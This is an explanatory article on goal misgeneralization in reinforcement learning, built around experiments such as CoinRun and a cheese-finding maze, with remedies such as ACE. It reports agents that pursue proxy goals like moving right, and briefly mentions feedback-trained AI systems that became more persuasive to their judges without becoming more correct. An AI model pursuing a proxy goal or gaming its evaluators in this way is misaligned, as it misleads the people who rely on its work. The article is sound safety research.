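# How test environments with built-in spurious correlations expose goal misgeneralization

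## How a confounded test environment is built

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores its behaviour. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network, which training adjusts so that the agent collects more reward.

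Games suit this kind of training because a program can generate unlimited levels, each with its own layout and object positions. The program's settings determine how often each kind of level appears, and the resulting mix is called a distribution. An agent learns on a training distribution, and experimenters then evaluate it on a test distribution, which may be the same or different.

Designers of a confounded test environment deliberately build a coincidence into the training levels and remove it at test, so that the agent's behaviour shows which of two goals it learned. In CoinRun, a side-scrolling arcade game, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels that Langosco, Koch and colleagues built for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the coin is always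 at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that does well in these levels may have learned to go for the coin or to run to the end of the level, and its training score would be the same either way.

### Cause, cue and confounder

The design depends on distinguishing the cause of the reward, the cue and the confounder, which the literature often conflates. Contact with the coin causes the reward, since the scoring code checks only for that. The end wall is a cue, an observable feature that predicts the reward in training without producing it. The confounder is the common cause that links the cue to the reward. In most game environments this is the level generator, which decides where a level ends and puts both the wall and the coin there. The agent repeatedly sees coins and walls together but never observes the generator.

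Many papers use "confounder" to mean the cue. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reserves the term for hidden variables that make the same action in the same situation turn out differently from one episode to the next, and treats misleading visible features as a separate problem. The agent's own policy can also be a confounder, as the generator can. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studies correlations that the policy creates. For instance, an agent that always takes the same route will see the same sights before every reward, though only its habit connects them. The builder of a game knows the confounder because they put it there. Where nobody knows the common cause in advance, one can hold a suspected cause constant and see whether the association disappears, as *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) does for the stored experience of AI agents.

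An invented example has 100 training levels and 100 test levels. Each level has one spot at the end, beside the wall, and another on a ledge halfway along. The coin is at the end in the training levels and on the ledge in the test levels. Counting both spots in every level gives 400 spots.

| | Wall beside the spot | No wall beside the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Coin on the spot (pays 10) | 100 in training, 0 at test | 0 in training, 100 at test |
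| No coin on the spot (pays 0) | 0 in training, 100 at test | 100 in training, 0 at test |

In the training levels, the coin and the wall always appear together, so the 10-point reward could come from reaching either one. Even a million more levels of the same kind would not favour either hypothesis. The test levels add the two missing cases, a coin without a wall and a wall without a coin. An agent that has learned that the coin gives the reward now stops at the ledge where the coin is, while one that has learned that the wall gives the reward runs on to the end and gets nothing.

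The same table works outside games. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) crosses the correct answer with the misleading attribute and compares the error in the worst cell with the average error. The average can stay low even when a model relies on the attribute, because few cases fall in the cells where doing so causes errors.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

An agent can fail the test levels in two ways. The first is a capability failure, where the agent falls into the first pit or gets stuck against a crate, which would be incompetent whatever its goal. The second is what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization, where the agent clears every obstacle and goes efficiently to the wrong place. It gets low reward in the new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. It appears to pursue a proxy goal based on the cue, which earns nearly the same reward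 as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

One formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the agent's trajectory, the sequence of states and moves it went through. One explanation is a mixture of goal-seekers, each with its own possible reward function. The other is a mixture of fixed policies with no goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if the goal-seekers explain its test trajectories better on average and its reward is low. The researchers could compute both explanations in a small gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.0674. A fully correct policy also scored 0.9999, so the comparison detects only competence, and the reward is needed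 to show whether the policy pursues the right goal. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so experimenters mostly judge from behaviour.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. Without the capability requirement, an agent that carried on to the wall because it had never learned to jump up to the ledge would count as having the wrong goal, when in fact it lacked a skill.

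Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues set no formal reference value either. The objection is fair, and newer work has not fully answered it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, require that the agent be fully capable at some other goal on the new distribution and "very suboptimal" at the one it trained on, but they don't quantify "very". In practice, a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with a baseline, such as what a random policy would get.

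Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, the better-known problem in which the reward itself is written wrongly. Suppose CoinRun's designer had mistakenly awarded 10 points for touching the end wall. An agent that ran to the wall and ignored the coin would then get full marks. In the confounded environment, an agent could make the same run and score zero. The two problems can therefore be told apart by the agent's score under the reward it trained on, which is high if the reward was wrong and low if the goal misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as incorrect in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the coin as its example of goal misgeneralization. Its example of a misspecified goal is an experiment in which AI systems trained on people's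 feedback became more persuasive to the people judging their answers, but were not correct more often.

### The recipe

The designer starts with a reward that is correct in every level, including those the agent rarely or never sees in training. If the reward were wrong in those levels, it would be unclear whether an agent that misbehaved there had learned the wrong goal or had done what it was rewarded for. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, and concede that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. In a game the assumption is easy to meet, since a line of code can check whether the agent touched the coin.

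The designer then chooses a cue, which can be a place, a direction, a colour, a useful tool or another player. The agent has to be able to observe it, and the cue should still be there to pursue once it no longer leads to reward. A wall that remains at the end of the level, for example, can expose both reliance on a cue and a proxy goal. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a pole-balancing task in which four variables describe the physics and eight more track the best action during training but become random noise at test. An agent that relied on those eight will do worse, but random noise gives it nothing to pursue, so the task can expose reliance on a cue but not a proxy goal.

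The designer then decides how tightly the cue tracks the reward, and for this it helps to say exactly which levels tell the two goals apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. With V(π; θ) for the return, or total discounted reward, that policy π can expect in level θ, the condition is:

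argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_intended(π; θ)

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. This shortfall is the policy's regret in the level. The designer chooses the constant C, which must be zero or more, to set a numerical threshold for "low reward".

A level can be distinguishing only if the goal is away from the cue, but moving the goal away is not always enough, because training in the level must also be able to penalise pursuit of the proxy. If the cheese is in the only corridor that leads to the corner of a maze, a mouse heading straight for the corner will reach the cheese as early as any mouse could, so the level is not distinguishing. If there are two equally short routes to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, the level is distinguishing, since a corner-seeking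 mouse may take the other. The mouse may also happen to take the route with the cheese, which is why the definition calls such levels "possibly" distinguishing.

With the two kinds of level defined, one generator can produce mostly non-distinguishing levels and another mostly distinguishing ones, and the training distribution is a blend:

training levels = (1 − α) × non-distinguishing + α × distinguishing

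Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the cue, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and added runs at 0 and 1 for comparison. At α = 0, the cue predicts the goal perfectly. At α = 0.01, an agent that goes for the wall and always misses the displaced coin loses 10 points in one level out of a hundred, or 0.1 points per level on average. They prove that approximately optimal training can leave a loss that small uncorrected.

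Layouts, obstacles, enemies, starting positions and everything else apart from the cue should vary as much as possible. Otherwise the agent can memorise a sequence of moves instead of learning general skills. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a gridworld in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved during training. When the goal and lava were moved, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal, so by the definitions above it looks more like a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by adapting Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates a new layout for every level.

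At test time, the designer breaks the correlation and ideally changes nothing else. If the physics, obstacles and reward stay the same, a fall in score has one obvious explanation. The agent must not have trained on the test distribution, or the experiment would measure how fast it adapts instead of what it had already learned.

The next step is to check that the agent still has its skills in the test environment. One way, used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is to score the same test run under both the intended goal and the proxy goal. A high proxy return with a low intended return points to a wrong goal, and two low returns point to lost skill. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, build a check for lost skill into their outcome measure. They place agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes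 per pair, and record how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. A large share of "neither" outcomes would suggest that the agent could no longer navigate the mazes.

The last step is to measure how often the agent gets the coin by accident. An agent running right will bump into some coins on the way, and these count toward its raw score. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit the coin if it treated the coin as invisible, and Shah and colleagues tested their agent in levels where the coin was invisible. Suppose an agent collects 45 coins in 100 ordinary levels and 40 in 100 levels where the coin is invisible. Judging by the raw score, the agent pursues the coin nearly half the time, but luck can explain all but five of the 45 coins.

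### Why the recipe does not guarantee a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not at test. Without the diversity, the agent tends to memorise moves, which leads to a capability failure. The proxy is necessary because an agent that scores well in training must be pursuing something that correlates with the reward there. If everything that correlates with the reward in training also does so at test, the agent will do well at test too.

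The conditions are not sufficient, since an agent that learned to fetch the coin also satisfies them. It trained on the same diverse levels, with the same wall as a possible proxy goal, and scored equally well. When the training data fit both goals equally well, which one the agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in leaning towards some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy when it uses simpler features than the intended goal, or when it is denser, meaning that it gives the agent something to collect more often along the way. The network's random starting values also play a part.

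Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. If the two goals diverge substantially outside those distributions, a training method that could return any agent that is fully capable in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal, though the result doesn't show how likely this is.

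Estimating how likely an agent is to learn each possible goal takes experiments, and the results so far depend on details. Brown and Young found that their agents tended to follow the shape of a training goal more than its colour. They also found that features rewarded in a first stage of training still influenced the agents after a second stage had rewarded something else. So two agents that finish training in the same environment can have different goals because of what each learned before.

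This also works without a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe a toy assistant that books flights for a user, Alice, by searching for weights on three features that reproduce her past choices. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights. In the examples, she always picked the non-stop flight because her dislike of stops decided every choice. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 reproduce those choices equally well. An assistant that happens to find these weights will act as if Alice enjoys expensive night flights, and in the test case it books the worst flight on the list.

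A successful demonstration therefore shows that goal misgeneralization can happen under the chosen conditions, but it is little evidence of how often it happens when nobody has arranged them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own examples, many of which they designed to show goal misgeneralization.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Researchers built spurious correlations into training data for image classifiers before they did so for agents. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They then showed people 10 of the classifier's predictions, in which it misclassified a wolf without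 snow and a husky with snow.

Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the goal. That reading is possible but hard to check, because a classifier gives only one label per picture. When it calls a husky a wolf, one can say that it competently detected snow or that it is bad at recognising wolves, and the label fits both descriptions. The difficulty shows in Shah and colleagues' list of surviving capabilities, where four such image classifiers all have the same entry, "image feature detection". An agent in a game, by contrast, makes hundreds of moves, and its jumps over pits are evidence of skill whatever its goal is. Langosco and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and goal to the reward function, so one can be intact while the other is wrong.

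## CoinRun: the coin at the end of the level

OpenAI researchers built CoinRun in 2018 to test whether an agent trained on some levels of a game could play levels it had never seen, according to Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so the ordinary game already contains the spurious correlation needed to test for goal misgeneralization. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun for what they believe was the first demonstration of goal misgeneralization in a trained agent. They called it an objective robustness failure at the time. Their 2022 revision, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added tests of which proxy the agent had learned.

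The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Its only reward was 10 points for the coin. Its network received only the current screen image and had no memory of earlier ones.

In testing, the researchers put the coin at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting some coins only when it ran into them along the way. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

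The test may look unfair, since training gave the agent no way to tell the two goals apart. Koch and colleagues accept this, but reply that the same ambiguity makes the problem hard. More realistic environments are also likely to contain features that correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. The researchers hypothesize that the agent learned to head for the end of the level because "move as far right as possible" is a very simple rule in terms of actions, whereas going for the coin requires finding it in the image first.

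### How often the agent took the coin

Videos of an agent jumping over a coin can't show how often this happens, and Shah and colleagues, who built their own version of the experiment, label their videos as cherry-picked. Koch and colleagues measured the frequency for a series of agents. They placed the coin randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, then tested every agent with the coin placed randomly in every level. These percentages are close to α, the share of distinguishing levels, but slightly above it, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lands at the end of the level or directly in the agent's way.

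The researchers counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as a goal failure if it reached the end without the coin. Goal failures became rarer as the share of levels with randomly placed coins rose, and most of the improvement came with the first 2%. The researchers published the rates only as a chart, which one commenter on their forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read as showing a drop to about a third at 2%. The commenter also noticed that capability failures became more frequent. This may be because the agent had begun to look for coins, which takes more skill than only running right, and had not yet acquired that skill.

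Two per cent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000. An agent that missed the coin in all of them would have lost only 0.2 points per level on average across the full set, yet that small difference was enough to change the behaviour that most of the training produced. The two per cent figure is specific to CoinRun, and agents in some other environments need a larger share.

The 2022 paper's invisible-coin baseline estimates how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. The agent that had never seen a displaced coin still took the coin somewhat more often than that. Greater skill can't explain the difference, because the baseline is for an agent that plays equally well but doesn't react to coins.

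Langosco and colleagues do not explain the small surplus over the baseline, but the earlier forum post suggests an explanation. jbkjr and Langosco looked at which parts of a CoinRun network respond to which objects. In ordinary levels, one feature clearly picked out coins. When the coin's position was random, several features responded to coins, but only in combination with other objects, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. If the network recognises a coin mainly in familiar surroundings, an agent could go for the coin when the scene resembles the end of a training level and run past it elsewhere. That would produce the surplus without any general pursuit of coins. The two researchers call this part of their analysis inconclusive, and the explanation remains a guess.

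The same post also reports a test, in the altered levels, of a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. That agent ignored the coin too, so the result does not depend on one team's training run.

### Coin, wall or direction

An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level could be heading for the end wall or just moving right. Both produce the same behaviour in CoinRun because the wall is as far right as the agent can go. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by examining two parts of the agent.

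The training method, called PPO, is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic looks at the same picture and estimates the value V of the situation, meaning how much reward the agent can still expect from there. During training, the critic's estimates serve to judge the actor's moves, using a quantity of this form:

surprise = reward + 0.999 × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

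Training makes a move more likely when the surprise is positive, meaning the move turned out better than expected, and less likely when it is negative. PPO combines these quantities over many steps, but the actor and critic keep the same roles. The actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when it chooses a move, so its choices can come to conflict with them.

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues collected its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The critic therefore predicted a reward at the end wall even when there was no coin to provide it.

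They also computed which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but the coin occasionally stood out, and they concede that it might have had some influence. Buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The averages over 950 images are stronger evidence than these pixel maps, which are hard to interpret.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion for the network as a whole. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin at the end and paired it with an expert trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They trained a separate network on the random-coin levels to choose which of the two should move at each step. When this network received the raw image, it chose the expert 11.4% of the time if a coin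 was present and never if there was none. When it received only the first agent's internal features, it chose the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without. It tended to choose the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

The second network would have benefited from knowing where the coin was, so its failure to use the coin suggests that the agent's features contained little or no information about it. This evidence is indirect, because the features could have contained the information in a form the second network failed to extract. It also seems inconsistent with the surplus over the invisible-coin baseline, though the two teams trained separate agents and results can vary with the random seed.

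The critic's estimates suggest that the agent is heading for the wall. To test whether the actor's actions matched these estimates, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. With this change, the possible proxies lead to different behaviour.

| What the actor may have learned | Random coin, solid wall | Random coin, permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
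| Go to the wall | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Goes through the wall and keeps going |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time, still moving right, so the chance that this agent stops at such a wall is probably below 3%. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

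So the critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's rule as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Moving right was a proxy for reaching the wall, which was itself a proxy for the coin. Both proxies were harmless in training because the walls were solid and the level ended at the coin, so the agent was never beyond a wall, where moving right would have been a mistake by the critic's standard.

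"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributes the split between the actor and the critic to different inductive biases, even though both use the same image-processing network. Their tasks also differ. The critic has to predict reward from an image, and a visible end wall is an excellent predictor. The actor only has to choose a button, and in these levels "right" is nearly always a good choice.

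Because of this split, anyone who tried to infer the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent stops at the wall. Correcting the critic might not be enough either, since Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### The agents-and-devices test

The permeable wall shows which proxy best predicts the agent's behaviour, but not whether that behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues address this with a formal definition that compares goal-seekers, which they call agents, with fixed rules, which they call devices. They worked it out in full on a 20-by-20 grid, adapting earlier work by co-author Laurent Orseau.

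The first hypothesis is that a trajectory τ came from a goal-seeker. This goal-seeker has some target square, with every accessible square equally likely in advance, and it heads for the target except for a share ε of its moves, which it makes at random. Averaging over all targets and all values of ε from 0 to 1 gives the probability of the trajectory under this hypothesis:

p_agent(τ) = average of p(τ | target, ε)

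The second hypothesis is that the trajectory came from a device. A device is a lookup table that turns the kind of square straight ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) into a move, again with a share ε of random moves. The same averaging, over all possible tables, gives p_device(τ). With equal initial weight on both hypotheses, the probability that the trajectory came from a goal-seeker is:

p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

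The researchers then wrote scripts to generate four kinds of trajectory. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
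| Knows one memorised path and moves at random off it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows the misgeneralizing script. The gap between 14.1 and 30 means that pursuit of a target explains its path roughly eight million times better than a fixed rule does. For the incapable script in the third row, the fixed rule is the better explanation by about 14 to 1.

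That second verdict is less impressive than it looks. The incapable script makes up to 50 random moves, and guessing each of 50 moves among four directions would give a score of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so the best available explanation does no better than guessing. The test correctly identified noise rather than a goal, but this case didn't check whether it could recognise a competent fixed rule.

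Besides the amount of computation the measure needs outside a small grid, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to say in advance which goals are plausible and how likely each one is. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made up of several agents doesn't fit naturally into either category. They applied the measure to scripted paths, not to the trained CoinRun agent, whose goal they inferred from its behaviour.

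### A goal or a habit

If the actor simply moves right, one could object to the whole experiment on the grounds that the actor has a habit rather than a goal. The permeable wall strengthens this objection, because an agent trying to reach the end of the level should stop at the wall, whereas an agent that only moves right will continue through it.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent the same way Langosco and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

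Koch and colleagues could reply with their definition of a goal, which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Under this definition, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The network need not represent the goal explicitly. They exclude the trivial "goal" of doing whatever the policy does, since allowing it would make the definition empty. A habit can count as a goal on this view, and they class CoinRun as an "action space proxy", in which a simple pattern of action replaces the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are just as cautious in their wording, describing policies that behave "as if" in pursuit of a proxy.

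The reply answers the charge of misusing a word. But if prediction is the standard, "reach the end of the level" can't be the agent's goal, because it fails to predict what the agent does at the permeable wall. That leaves "move right", which predicts the same behaviour whether it is a goal or a habit.

A second reply is that the agent times its jumps and dodges moving enemies, which a blind habit could not do. That is true, but a set of reactions to whatever is directly in front of the agent would be enough. The coin scores are also weak evidence of skill, because coins lie all along the level and a clumsy player passes many before it dies. How often the script and the trained agent reach the end would be a better measure, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report it.

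An agent pursuing a goal, unlike one following a habit, usually changes its route when the usual one fails. If its goal is to reach the right-hand end, it should go left for a while when the only way there starts on the left. None of the CoinRun tests described so far checks for this. The grid test doesn't fill the gap, because its misgeneralizing script took shortest paths to one square from random starting points and so had to move in various directions. A script that keeps going whenever the next square is empty would be much closer to the CoinRun agent, but none of the four scripts worked this way.

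Maze experiments offer better evidence that trained agents can have something like goals. Brown and Young tested whether their agents' choices between pairs of objects were consistent. They gave each object a score, so that the chance of an agent choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with about half for guessing. Training had not rewarded consistency between objects, and some of the colours and shapes were new. Each maze was also new, so always moving in one direction would not have brought the agents to the objects they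 favoured. The result shows that agents of this general kind can have stable preferences, but not that the CoinRun agent had any.

Trinh and colleagues had their CoinRun agent ask an expert for help whenever it was unsure which move to make. It asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the displaced coin, which might be a sign that it had a goal. One interpretation they offer is that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. If so, the coin was part of the agent's goal, but that fits badly with their finding that the agent's features don't seem to represent the coin. A simpler explanation is that the level ended at that spot in training, so the agent never had to choose a move while standing at a wall with no coin.

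Later writers have often chosen the strongest reading of the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that learned the goal "go to the end of the level", a reading that the permeable wall counts against. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites goal misgeneralization studies, with CoinRun as the classic case, as the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence", although it describes what the agent learned as a directional preference. The experiment shows that an agent with a correct reward can play capably and still miss what it was rewarded for. It is weak evidence that goals emerge in a richer sense, with planning towards a chosen outcome.

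### Learning two rewards instead of one

If the training data don't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level, one option is to keep both hypotheses and decide between them later. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a method from the Oxford startup Aligned AI.

Methods in this family train several models on the same labelled examples and push them to rely on different features. In one existing version, the models must agree on the labelled data, but a penalty applies when one model's predictions on new, unlabelled data help predict another's. In CoinRun, one model could then score a picture highly because the agent is at the far right and another because the agent is at the coin, and both would be right about every training level. ACE itself is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not its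 algorithm.

The agent first trained in ordinary levels, which provided examples of situations that did and did not lead to reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right and receiving no reward, and stored the first 50 steps of each. ACE used the old and new data to produce two candidate reward functions, one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end and one that rewarded getting the coin.

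Armstrong and colleagues tested two ways of using the two candidate rewards. A "prudent" agent maximised their average and needed no further information. For the full ACE agent, a person looked at two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly, and picked the one that showed success, which provided one bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in random-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

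| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The agents differed in behaviour as well as score. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right wall with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin, which a habit of moving right can't explain. In another level, monsters stood beyond the coin. The standard agent stayed on the left, but the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and finished the level before the monsters could reach it.

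The paper describes the result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, based on the two agents' margins over the script (16.20 points against 3.63). The number of coins collected improves by about a fifth. Comparing margins is still reasonable, since most of the raw score comes from coins that any right-moving player would hit.

A more serious problem is that the ACE agent trained in random-coin levels before its test and the standard agent did not, so part of the gain could come from practice. The comparison also lacks an agent trained on random coins with the true reward throughout, which would show how close 71.70% comes to the best achievable score. And although the game gave no reward in the new levels, the person's answer was information about the reward. ACE needed only that one answer and 50 levels without any reward, whereas the 2% remedy needs about 2,000 levels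 in which the coin is displaced and the game gives the correct reward. The scores of the two remedies can't be compared directly, because the teams used different baselines.

Press coverage made ACE sound more independent than it was. Kahn writes that ACE tests which hypothesis best accounts for the new data, but in the paper a person makes that choice, and Armstrong and colleagues say that building an agent that chooses for itself is future work. Kahn also says the weakest player acted randomly, but it always moved right. He adds that Stuart Armstrong, the company's co-founder, saw good progress with half as many example levels, and that the company had applied for a patent.

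Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask an expert for help instead of trying to correct its goal. They tested five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next move, over 1,000 test levels. Using any of the five to decide when to ask led to more coins than never asking, but asking at random moments led to more coins than any of them. An agent that becomes unsure only at the right-hand wall has already passed the coin, while random requests often bring in the expert early enough to get it.

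*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) has since turned the question of when to ask for help into a benchmark with a range of environments. ACE appears to have had no direct successor on CoinRun in 2025 or 2026. New experiments on goal misgeneralization in those years have mostly used mazes and gridworlds, where the designer can control more precisely what the agent sees and where the reward is.

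## The maze: cheese in the corner

A maze avoids one weakness of CoinRun as a test, because always moving in one direction won't take an agent to a particular corner of a maze it has never seen. Langosco and colleagues adapted Procgen's maze game, following an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The agent is a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. The ordinary game puts the cheese at a random spot, but the adapted version always put it in the top right corner during training.

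When the researchers tested the agent with the cheese at random spots, it ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner, the spurious cue in this environment.

### Spreading the cheese over a region

Langosco and colleagues then weakened the correlation between the cheese and the corner. They trained a series of agents on mazes with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region in the top right, and varied the region's side from 1 to 16 squares. They tested every agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with a larger region did better, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since heading for the exact corner stops being a perfect strategy as soon as the cheese can be a few squares away.

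One possible reason is that a slightly different proxy still works in training when the region is wider. "Go to the top right part of the maze, then look for cheese" succeeds in the training levels whatever the size of the region, and fails only when the cheese is in another part of the maze. Maze size also matters, because many mazes fill only part of the game's grid of 25 by 25 squares. A 5 by 5 region covers 4% of the largest maze and all of the smallest ones, so an agent trained with this region had some experience of cheese far from the corner, though only in small mazes.

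### Inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines what the agent trained with the 5-by-5 region had learned. Procgen's mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest path to any square. The paths to the cheese and the corner start out together and usually split at what the researchers call the decision square. They generated 10,000 mazes, then dropped those without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239. In these mazes the cheese is never on the way to the corner, so a mouse heading for the corner can't pick it up by accident, the way the CoinRun agent often picked up the coin.

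The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it had learned more than just to go to the corner, even though the cheese had always been near the corner during training. The agents trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not go for cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 area.

Mini and colleagues tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line. Together, the three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because the mouse has to walk around walls, so only the number of steps should matter. The researchers are more cautious about this effect than about the other two, but they take it as a sign that seeing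 cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. A single policy that weighs how near the cheese is against a tendency to head for the corner would produce the same statistics, so choosing between the two descriptions is partly a matter of taste. Either way, the result complicates the view that the agent learned one wrong goal.

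About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers found that high values in 11 of these channels marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese at a different spot, and in 11% when the cheese was at the same spot. A second measure, the average shift in move probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes, showed a smaller difference. The shift was 1.26% with values from a random maze and 0.88% with values from a maze that had the cheese at the same spot. The researchers describe this result as somewhat weaker than they expected.

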